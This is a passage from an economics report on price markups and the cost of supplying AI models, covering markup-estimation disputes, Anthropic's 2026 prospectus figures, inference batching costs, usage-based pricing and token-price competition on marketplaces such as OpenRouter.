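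Other economists have changed how the elasticity is estimated. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2024) used census data on American factories and found that markups rose when they estimated one elasticity for each broad industry, but were flat when they used narrower industries. Demirer (2025) allowed for technology that makes labour in particular more productive, which removed most of the increase in markups he would otherwise have found in American manufacturing.

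| Study | Years | Choice made | Markup at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger | 1980–2016 | Direct costs only | 1.21 to 1.61 |
| De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger | 1980–2016 | Overhead as a separate input | 0.98 to 1.32 |
| Traina | 1950–2016 | Direct costs only | 1.19 to 1.45 |
| Traina | 1950–2016 | Direct costs plus overhead | 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Foster and colleagues | 1977–2012 | Broad industries | 1.35 to 1.48 |
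| Foster and colleagues | 1977–2012 | Narrow industries | 1.25 to 1.25 |
| Demirer | 1961–2018 | All inputs improve equally | 1.30 to 1.50 |
| Demirer | 1961–2018 | Labour may improve faster | 1.25 to 1.30 |

The sample is also in dispute. Benkard and colleagues (2025) found that the code behind the 2020 paper dropped every observation with no figure for overhead, 27 percent of the total, although the main calculation didn't use that figure. The missing firms tended to have lower markups, and leaving them out made the rise in markups look steeper. De Loecker and Eeckhout have defended their sample, and Benkard and colleagues have replied again.

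Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, and Chad Syverson, in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019), asked how such large markups could fit with the rest of the economy. The comparison depends on an identity that Fernald and colleagues also use:

(average cost / marginal cost) / markup = 1 − profit share

Average cost divided by price is the part of each dollar of revenue that isn't profit. If average and marginal cost were equal, a markup of 1.61 would mean that 38 percent of revenue was pure profit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger put the profit rate at about 8 percent in 2016, up from 1 percent in 1980. For both their markup and profit estimates to hold, average cost must have risen from about 1.20 times marginal cost to about 1.48 times.

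On these figures, about three quarters of the rise in markups covered fixed costs and one quarter was profit, though this is only approximate because it applies a formula for one firm to averages across many. The dispute over whether overhead is a fixed or variable cost therefore matters less for profits than it first appears. Markups rose a great deal if overhead is fixed, but mainly to cover it, and hardly rose if it is variable.

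Older methods that compare the growth of inputs and output across whole industries usually give markups of only 1.03 to 1.06. Fernald and colleagues cite a 2026 update by Ahmad and colleagues, covering 1949 to 2016, in which markups are still modest. Different data don't fully explain the gap, since De Loecker and Warzynski also got fairly low markups when they applied the growth method to their own firm-level data. It is reasonable to believe that some large American firms have higher markups than in 1980, but nobody has established how much the average has risen.

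### Superstar firms and intangible capital

Basu warns that a few firms can come to dominate an industry either because competition has weakened or because it has become so effective that customers have moved to the most efficient firms. David Autor and colleagues (2020) argued for the second explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They found that wages had fallen as a share of output mostly because sales had moved to firms that already paid out a small share in wages, with much less change inside the typical firm. This matches the finding that the median markup barely moved while the average rose.

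Larger firms do not always mean higher markups, however. *New Evidence on the Markup of Prices Over Marginal Costs* covers American industries from 1988 to 2015 and defines megafirms as those with at least 10,000 employees. The typical markup was about 1.3 and rose over the period. Sectors with more megafirms did not have higher markups, though there was some evidence that markups grew in sectors where the presence of megafirms was increasing.

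Many of the firms that grew were in services. In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg studied American firms between 1977 and 2013. They found that national concentration rose in services, retailing and wholesaling, and that the leading firms grew by opening in more places. A restaurant chain that enters fifty new towns increases its national market share while giving diners in each town one more place to eat, so national concentration can be a poor guide to the choices people have. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg attribute the expansion to technologies that have a high fixed cost but reduce marginal cost in every location.

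Much of that fixed cost is intangible capital, which consists of lasting assets without physical form, such as software, data, designs and organisational know-how. Suppose parcel companies charge $10 a delivery and each delivery costs them $8. A new routing system adds $1 million a year to a company's fixed costs and saves $1 per parcel. A company that delivers 5 million parcels a year gains $4 million from the system, while one that delivers 500,000 would lose $500,000 and so doesn't adopt it. The large company's marginal cost falls to $7, while the small company's stays at $8. If the large company then cuts its price to $9.50, its customers pay less, but its markup still rises from 1.25 to 1.36.

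Intangible capital doesn't always benefit customers. Crouzet and Eberly (2019) found that it was associated with the largest productivity gains in American consumer industries, and with the largest increases in market power in healthcare.

AI may be another such fixed cost. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which each firm pays a fixed amount to adopt AI, so large firms adopt it first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and regain some of that share. In the calibrated model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The paper puts current American use at about 18 percent, so the model predicts that concentration will fall as more firms adopt AI.

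Their data are partly consistent with this. They measured AI adoption as the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the leading firm's market share grew faster in industries where AI adoption grew faster, but this link almost vanished from 2019 to 2025. The link between AI adoption and markups lasted. In the later period, an industry whose AI adoption grew by one standard deviation more than average had about 4 percent more growth in its measured markup.

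But they measured the markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold. If a company replaces call-centre staff with software that its own engineers write, part of its spending may move from direct costs to overhead. The measured markup would then rise even if the company's prices and total costs stayed the same.

### Accounting cost and marginal cost

This problem affects every estimate based on company accounts, and it is worst for the firms this report is mainly about. The software firm in the earlier example sells 495,000 copies at $50.50, which brings in $25 million. It spends about half a million dollars on supplying copies and $10 million on writing the program. With an elasticity of one, the formula gives a markup of 50.5 if only the cost of supplying copies counts as variable, and 2.4 if the programmers' wages count as well. The first figure is correct if the program is finished.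 But if the firm has to keep improving it to attract each new group of customers, some of those wages depend on how much it sells, and the markup is between the two figures.

Accounts also leave out opportunity cost. The server company with 100 servers took in $1,150 a day and spent $150 running them, so the same calculation gives a markup of 7.7. Its true markup was one, since both its prices matched marginal cost once opportunity cost was counted. Fernald and colleagues explain that the relevant cost in a firm's decision about capital is what one more unit would be worth to it at that moment, which accounts don't record. AI companies have both problems because their models are costly to train and their chips are sometimes fully used and sometimes idle, so a reported margin is only a starting point for estimating what one more answer costs them.

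## What company accounts show about the cost of supplying AI

Generating an answer with an AI model uses time on expensive chips, space in their memory, and electricity. The cost depends on how much the model writes and how many other people the same chips are serving at the time.

### What one request uses

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's trained parameters from memory, and how fast they can do this usually limits how fast the model writes. The chips process a user's question much faster because they can work on many of its tokens at once. Output therefore costs more to supply than input, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026). Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, one of its Claude models, the investment research firm Sacra reports in *Anthropic*.

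Sellers save money by batching, in which the chips read the parameters once and then write one token for each of many users. Suppose a group of chips costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and takes 20 milliseconds to read the parameters. In every round, the chips also read each conversation's working memory, which takes another 0.1 milliseconds for a short conversation and 1 millisecond for one ten times as long. The chips have room for 100 short conversations or 10 long ones at a time.

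| Conversations at once | Time per round | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short | 20.1 ms | 50 | $201 |
| 10 short | 21 ms | 476 | $21 |
| 100 short | 30 ms | 3,333 | $3 |
| 10 long | 30 ms | 333 | $30 |

These are average costs. If the chips are serving 50 short conversations, a 51st slows each round by 0.1 milliseconds and uses a little more electricity, so its marginal cost is close to zero. When all 100 places are full, the seller must make the next customer wait, turn somebody away or rent more chips. Marginal cost therefore stays low until the places are full and then jumps, as it did for the server company.

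Batching also makes price cuts hard to interpret. A seller may lower its price because its chips are newer or more fully used, or because it has decided to accept a smaller margin, and PitchBook points out that a price list doesn't show which.

Caching stores the results of work that chips have already done on a piece of text, so they can be reused when, for example, a lawyer asks several questions about the same long contract. Anthropic charges less for input that it can reuse this way. It also discounts work that can wait, which a seller can run when its chips would otherwise have spare capacity.

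Long reasoning raises the price of a request. At the Opus 5.5 prices, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs the customer 1.8 cents. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which sellers bill as output, the charge rises to 21.8 cents. An agent fixing a bug may make dozens of such requests as it reads files, edits them and runs tests.

### Training, research and inference

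Research includes the experiments and trial runs that come before training, many of which never lead to a product. Training produces the model, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Training is a fixed cost, since it is the same however many requests the model answers, while inference is closer to a variable cost.

The same chips can often do all three jobs, and a company may rent them under one contract. Its accountants then have to decide how much of the bill to assign to the answers that customers bought.

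### Two ratios from one prospectus

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares on the stock market, gave the public its first detailed accounts from a leading AI company. Auditors had checked the annual figures but not those for 2026.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure expense, which covers all types of computing, was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about 55 percent of revenue.

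Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives a much smaller figure of $2.4 billion for the cost of revenue for the tokens that Anthropic served to customers. At that cost, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold, would be about 85 percent. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by The Information's Palazzolo, gives the same margin. Before the public filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter.

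The margin depends heavily on which computing counts as a cost of sales. If all computing did, the first-half margin would be 45 percent. If the $2.4 billion cost of sales was all computing, Anthropic spent another $6.5 billion on computing for training, research and anything else it doesn't treat as a direct cost of serving customers.

Kahn adds that cost of revenue rose by 135 percent in a year. It must therefore have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, which implies a gross margin of only 12 percent. The margin may have risen since then because each token became much cheaper to supply, because customers moved to more expensive models, or because the chips were used closer to capacity. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these contributed. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic published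 neither the number of tokens it sold nor its revenue and cost per token. American oil producers have to disclose the equivalent figures for barrels of oil.

The next table shows total computing costs over a longer period. The 2025 figures come from *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), which drew on Reuters' reporting of a draft. The 2026 figures come from Sacra, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure.

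| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Computing as share of revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | 160% | −$8.1bn |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | $1.0bn |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of the cost of supplying AI. $94.3 billion of the loss arose because the company's rising value made the shares it owed to investors worth more.

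### Why neither ratio is marginal cost

The 15 cents of direct cost in each dollar of sales may not equal marginal cost, because it may leave out some costs that rise with sales and include others that don't. If the two were equal, prices would be nearly seven times marginal cost.

Free use is one reason it is hard to work out the cost of supplying AI from company accounts, because free users' questions run on the same chips as paying customers' questions. A company that books free use as marketing will report a higher gross margin than one that books it as a cost of revenue, even if their services are identical. Neither method shows the cost of answering one more paid question.

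Cloud companies' commissions are part of marginal cost, whichever line of the accounts they appear on. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Kedrosky (2026) notes in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that these companies take a cut. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If all of that were commissions, on top of the $2.4 billion of other variable costs, variable cost would be 34 percent of revenue and the markup would be 2.9. Commissions must be lower than $3.17 billion, since that figure also covers advertising and sales campaigns.

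Commissions also make companies' gross margins hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps $25, and computing costs $15. An AI company that records the full $100 as revenue and the commission as a selling cost has a gross margin of 85 percent. One that records only the $75 it receives has a margin of 80 percent. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that the two companies count some cloud sales differently.

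Anthropic must pay for some of its capacity whether or not it uses it. Dina quotes a clause about its agreement with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." When part of that capacity is idle, producing another answer adds almost nothing to Anthropic's costs, even if the average cost per answer is high.

When capacity is full, average cost understates the cost of supplying more. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, about half of all its computing that quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that this "costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The cost of expanding was therefore well above the average.

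The quarterly figures give a rough idea of the difference. Computing costs rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue in the second quarter and by 80 cents in the third. These costs include training, so the comparison doesn't measure the marginal cost of an answer either. Price cuts also distort it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Adding that money back lowers the third-quarter figure only to 72 cents.

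Training is the hardest cost to classify. Answering one more query doesn't require another training run, but Kedrosky points out that models less than six months old produced more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. If a model costs $2 billion to train and Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar it brings in, the model must bring in about $2.35 billion to recover that cost before customers leave for a newer one. Anthropic's position resembles that of the software firm that must keep improving its program to win each new group of customers. The 85 percent margin leaves out nearly all the cost of developing models, while the 55 percent ratio counts research for future models against sales of current ones.

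### Paying for capacity in advance

Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which it has to pay for from the day they arrive, even if the seats are empty.

Dina reported from the draft prospectus that Anthropic had commitments of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80 percent of which it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. In the amended November filing, purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, including short-term deals and leases that had not yet begun. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045.

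A year of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic could cover a gap with the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September, including a credit line. But customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, and Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

These commitments affect prices as well as risk. If demand falls short, an AI company still has to pay for the chips, so it gains from any sale that brings in more than the extra running cost. Several companies in that position could undercut one another until none of them covers the cost of capacity. If demand exceeds the capacity they have contracted for, as it did in the third quarter, they compete for scarce chips instead.

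Jason Bloomberg argues in SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026) that AI companies may face diseconomies of scale, meaning that their average cost rises as they grow. By contrast, cloud companies' costs per server fell as they expanded. The rise in Anthropic's computing bill from 48 to 58 percent of revenue is weak evidence for his argument, because the bill had earlier fallen from 160 percent while the company was growing even faster. Anthropic attributes the third-quarter setback mainly to the expensive short-term capacity, which it expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. Distinguishing a temporary shortage from a lasting disadvantage of size requires the cost per token over several years, since both would look the same in a single quarter.

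Future accounts may also be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accountants treat such leases more like investments. The same chip can therefore affect reported profit differently depending on the type of contract.

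OpenAI's figures are less detailed. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, reported the company's audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Its total costs were 2.6 times its revenue, close to Anthropic's ratio of about 2.8 for the same year. These totals don't show whether either company made or lost money on an additional answer.

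### Has marginal cost returned to technology?

In January 2025, Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter *Fabricated Knowledge*, argued that models which reason at length had ended the era in which internet companies could set up their systems once and then add users at almost no cost. He wrote that "marginal costs now exist again" because more use of AI requires more computing.

His target was Aggregation Theory, Ben Thompson's account of how companies such as Google and Facebook came to dominate by attracting users they could serve at no additional cost. Thompson replied in April 2026 in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He argued that a company which owns AI chips will run them all the time anyway, and that the electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do. In his view, the important decision is what to use the chips for, so the real constraint is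 opportunity cost.

Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, had grown more slowly than investors hoped. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, explained that Microsoft had given chips to its own products and researchers first. If it had put all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters into Azure, she said, Azure would have grown by more than 40%. Thompson also thought a shortage of computing was one reason Anthropic had limited Mythos, then its most advanced model, to a small group of customers.

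Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "marginal cost". Thompson uses the term for what a company saves by leaving a chip idle. If it instead includes opportunity cost, as it did in the server example whenever every server was busy, then Thompson has explained where O'Laughlin's marginal cost comes from.

They differ on what happens next, and the accounts offer some evidence on this. O'Laughlin was right that heavier use leads to bigger bills. Anthropic rented more chips in the third quarter rather than just dividing a fixed stock among its customers. But its direct cost of revenue rose by 135 percent while revenue rose fourteenfold, so the return of marginal cost has not prevented high gross margins.

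Thompson predicted in April that Anthropic would buy more computing from cloud companies at a high price, and it did. He also expected Anthropic to cover the expense by charging more for Claude, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, but new model versions and contract discounts lowered prices overall, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

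In the server example, a shortage made the company more profitable because it owned the servers. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so much of the gain from a shortage goes to companies with chips to rent out.

Thompson also thinks that capacity may one day catch up with demand, and that serving AI will then have no meaningful marginal cost. This would last only as long as the surplus. If use kept growing or the chips wore out, the long-run cost would return because somebody would have to buy new chips, whereas a finished program doesn't have to be made again for each new group of users.

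His claim that Meta can serve consumers without any opportunity cost, because it has no cloud business, goes too far for a similar reason. Meta could instead use those chips to train models or rent them to a company that is short of capacity, so serving consumers has an opportunity cost unless the chips have no other use.

### Firms that build on bought models

Costs are much easier to classify for a company that builds a product on another company's model. Each request adds tokens to its invoice, so tokens are a variable cost, as wood is for the chair factory. The supplier pays for training, idle chips and electricity.

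Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant for a flat $20 a month and buys Opus 5.5 at list price. A light user uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a month, which cost the firm $6. A heavy user uses twenty times as many, which cost $120. If one customer in ten is a heavy user, the average cost is $17.40 and the firm has $2.60 per customer left for everything else. If heavy users become 15 percent of customers, the average cost rises to $23.10 and the firm loses $3.10 per customer, even though it still makes money on each light user.

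Adding customers doesn't solve this, because each one adds to the cost. A flat fee also attracts the people who plan to use the product most and gives them no reason to limit their use. Unlike with ordinary software, where extra use is nearly free, customers will make some requests that are worth less to them than the tokens cost.

A firm that buys AI from the leading companies can cut its costs by caching more, sending easy requests to a cheaper model, or switching away from those companies. Sacra reports that Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This gives Cursor more control over its costs, but Cursor still needs chips to run the model.

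A supplier may also compete with its customers. Anthropic sells tokens to Cursor and also sells Claude Code, a competing product. Producing those tokens costs Anthropic much less than it charges Cursor. If tokens that take 15 cents of computing to produce sell for a dollar, a coding firm that buys them has to treat the whole dollar as marginal cost, then add its own markup. This can give Claude Code a large cost advantage, but the advantage is smaller when Anthropic's chips are full, because Anthropic could then have sold the tokens used by Claude Code subscribers to other customers at full price.

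### From flat fees to metering

Application makers began to abandon generous flat plans in 2025, as people moved from asking short questions to giving agents long tasks. In June, the coding tool Cursor replaced the allowance of 500 fast requests on its $20 monthly plan with $20 worth of model use at the model makers' prices. Some customers ran out much sooner than they expected, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. GitHub also started enforcing monthly limits in June on requests to more powerful models in Copilot, its coding assistant, and charged four cents for each extra request.

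Charging per request still tracks cost poorly, because one request can use a few hundred tokens and another a million. Charging per token tracks it more closely. Model makers had the same problem with their own flat-rate plans. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025 after some subscribers had kept Claude Code running day and night.

By late 2026, Anthropic's self-service plan for larger organisations cost $20 a month per user, plus the ordinary price per token for all model use. Its agent service also charged 8 cents for each hour an agent was active. Individuals could still pay a flat $20, $100 or $200 a month for a limited amount of use. Metered use brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

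Metering protects the seller from heavy users but makes the customer's bill unpredictable. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic has since tried to move large customers to multiyear contracts, in which they promise to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens. These contracts resemble the prepaid budgets in Bergemann and colleagues' theory. They also pass some of the risk of idle chips to the customer, who has to pay the minimum even if it uses the model less than planned.

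## Sales data from the market for AI models

Company accounts give some idea of what AI costs to supply, but they can't show whether competition pushes prices towards that cost. Economists also need to see what customers do when one seller charges less than another. The market for AI models suits this because sellers publish prices in a common unit, the token, and many customers can switch models with little technical work.

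In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found rapid entry, falling prices and frequent changes of leader. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found the same pattern using only OpenRouter data in a 2026 article with the same main title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

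### Who sells AI models

Model makers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek train models. Inference providers run trained models on large groups of chips and sell the output. Marketplaces give customers one connection to many models and providers, and can send each request to a provider that is cheap or fast. OpenRouter, one such marketplace, charges a 5.5 percent fee on the credit customers buy. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and is the only company that sells them.

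Entry has been much easier for inference providers and makers of open-weight models than for makers of closed models. The number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. The number of model makers nearly doubled during 2025 to 85, but 75 of them made open-weight models. The number making closed models had stayed at ten since April.

OpenRouter lists nearly every model that developers can buy by the token, but its customers are mostly young firms and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of their tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter's share of the whole market at just under 1 percent. The Azure data track individual, more established firms, but those firms mostly bought OpenAI's models. Neither source covers chatbot subscriptions.

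### Identical models at different prices

Any firm with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, so this part of the market should come close to textbook price competition. Most open-weight models on OpenRouter had only one provider in late 2025, but 14 had at least ten.

Providers of the same model charged different prices. For some models, the standard deviation of prices across providers was as much as 1.7 times the average price. Differences in service explain part of this variation. Faster providers charged more, and about one provider in seven took over five times as long to start answering as the quickest provider of the same model. Providers can also save money by storing the model's parameters less precisely, so two firms that offer the same model may be selling slightly different versions of it.

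Prices of open-weight models moved as if sellers were watching one another. Weighted by use, they changed in 10.5 percent of weeks, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. Makers of closed models usually kept a model at its launch price and then sold its successor for about the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, cost as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The makers of closed models were competing on quality, a kind of competition that Chamberlin accused Lerner of neglecting.

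When several companies sell the same closed model, their prices are nearly identical. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to contracts in which the model maker fixes the price, although textbook price competition would also lead sellers to charge the same price.

### A thousandfold fall in price

To compare prices over time, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on an index that combines eight tests of skills such as mathematics, science and programming. They tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group. In two years, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000.

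The average price customers paid barely changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and moving between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers had switched to better models, and the token-weighted median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. The 2026 article compares this to personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities improved enormously, in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

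Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models but did not fall steadily for flagship models. Part of this difference comes from the method, because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so models that sell for less are excluded from the group.

Most customers don't buy the best model available. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best scored above 0.7. Customers used much stronger models for programming than for translation. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work.

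Demirer and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in willingness to pay, but the price someone pays is only a lower limit on what they would have paid. A lawyer who pays 16 cents for a useful answer might have paid a hundred times as much, in which case most of the answer's value is consumer surplus.

### The open-weight discount

Open-weight models were far cheaper than closed models with the same score. Demirer and colleagues estimated the gap by regressing the logarithm of price on the score and other features of 152 models. The coefficient for being open-weight was about −2, so an open-weight model cost e⁻², or 13 to 14 percent, of the price of a comparable closed one. The often-repeated figure of 90 percent cheaper comes from this estimate.

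If buyers cared only about price and test scores, almost nobody would buy the closed models. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open-weight share of tokens stayed below 30 percent. But in their weekly figures, it rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August and returned to 25 percent by December. Many customers evidently tried the cheaper open-weight models, and many then chose new closed ones, especially xAI's inexpensive Grok Code Fast 1.

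Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open-weight models, which gave them over 95 percent of the revenue. Open-weight models usually matched the best closed models' test scores within three to six months. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open-weight ones that were cheaper and scored higher.

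That figure extrapolates from less than 1 percent of the market. It also assigns no value to other reasons for choosing a closed model, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge. Customers may value privacy or support, or distrust Chinese suppliers, and a model that does well on public tests may do worse on a firm's own work. The $24.8 billion includes spending on things the tests don't measure, though part of it is probably waste.

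The discount can also be smaller for leading models. The investor Tunguz calculated in mid-2026 that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He compared one closed model with a selected group of open ones, without adjusting for their scores, so his result doesn't disprove the earlier estimate. But it suggests that open-weight models are not always cheap, particularly when they are very large.

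### What happens when a better model arrives

Demirer and colleagues also looked at the 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models hardly fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, gained users with no visible drop in the use of other models.

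This suggests that customers see two versions of Claude as much closer substitutes than Claude and Gemini. The method is fragile, though, because one large developer joining OpenRouter in the same week could make a release seem to expand the market. Twenty days is also little time for a firm to test a model and rebuild its product around it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that many customers kept using old models even where switching was easy, perhaps because testing a new one is expensive.

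Customers switched models a great deal over several months. Anthropic had half of the tokens on OpenRouter at its peak in early 2025, and Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI began taking share from both. The ten leading models in December 2025 together had about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

Most firms on Azure relied on one model at a time. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but a single model still accounted for over 90 percent of use at most of these firms. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting.

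An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models. This finding and the Azure one can both be true, since an app may pass on the choices of thousands of users with different preferences. The Azure data also cover only what a firm bought from Azure, so a firm that used GPT-4o there and Claude through Amazon would appear to use one model.

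### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

It is hard to estimate how demand responds to price by comparing different models, because better models tend to cost more and sell more. When Demirer and colleagues ignored quality differences between models, they got an elasticity of only 0.55. They therefore looked at how sales of the same open-weight model shifted among providers as the providers' relative prices changed.

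Their preferred estimate, from 32,539 daily observations, was 1.11. It allows for anything that affected all providers of a model on a given day and for lasting differences between providers. The standard error was 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are plausible.

An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for firms selling the same model. Under the Lerner rule, it would justify charging ten times marginal cost, which seems hard to sustain with a dozen rivals and easy entry. The estimate is probably low because customers take longer than a few days to notice a price cut and switch. It may also be biased downward if providers raise prices when demand is strong.

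For the market as a whole, the short-run elasticity should be lower than for one provider, because a customer who switches between providers adds nothing to total sales. Whether it is above or below one matters a great deal for AI companies' revenue. If the quantity sold is proportional to p^(−ε), spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). Halving the price then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Total spending |
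|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1.00 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.11 | up 116% | up 8% |
| 2.00 | up 300% | up 100% |

If the price elasticity of demand is one, a seller that halves its price sells twice as many tokens for the same revenue. Its profit falls unless the cost of producing each token also falls by at least half.

People who expect falling prices to increase spending often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new purposes. Suppose that chips produce twice as many tokens as before and the price per token halves. Demand for chips then grows only if customers more than double their use of tokens, which requires an elasticity above one.

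Rising token use therefore doesn't establish the paradox, since lower prices increase use at any elasticity above zero. Demirer and colleagues judged the paradox unlikely in the short run. They said demand might respond more over several years, as firms find new uses for cheaper AI, but their data can't show whether it will. The estimate covers only open-weight models on one marketplace, whose software chooses some of the providers.

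### Token prices in 2026

Two indexes allow a rough check on this estimate. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* averages the price of open and closed models, weighted by use. Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending, publishes an index of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that Silicon Data's index was 54 percent below its May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, and Ramp's was 48 percent below its February peak of $1.22.

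Prices have kept falling since. Silicon Data's index was at 65 cents on 21 November, 69 percent below its peak and 14 cents lower than a week earlier. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that Ramp's measure fell 21 percent in a month.

An average like this can fall even if no prices change. Suppose a frontier model costs $4 per million tokens and a smaller model costs 40 cents. If customers go from using the two equally to using the smaller one for 80 percent of their tokens, the average falls from $2.20 to $1.12. That 49 percent drop, about as large as those in October, would come only from a change in what people buy.

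Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, and that the share of use going to frontier models fell from about 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. Phillips also mentions customers who moved to open-weight models. These moves may have lowered Silicon Data's index, but Ramp's index leaves those models out, and only 3.6 percent of Ramp's customers used open-source or Chinese models.

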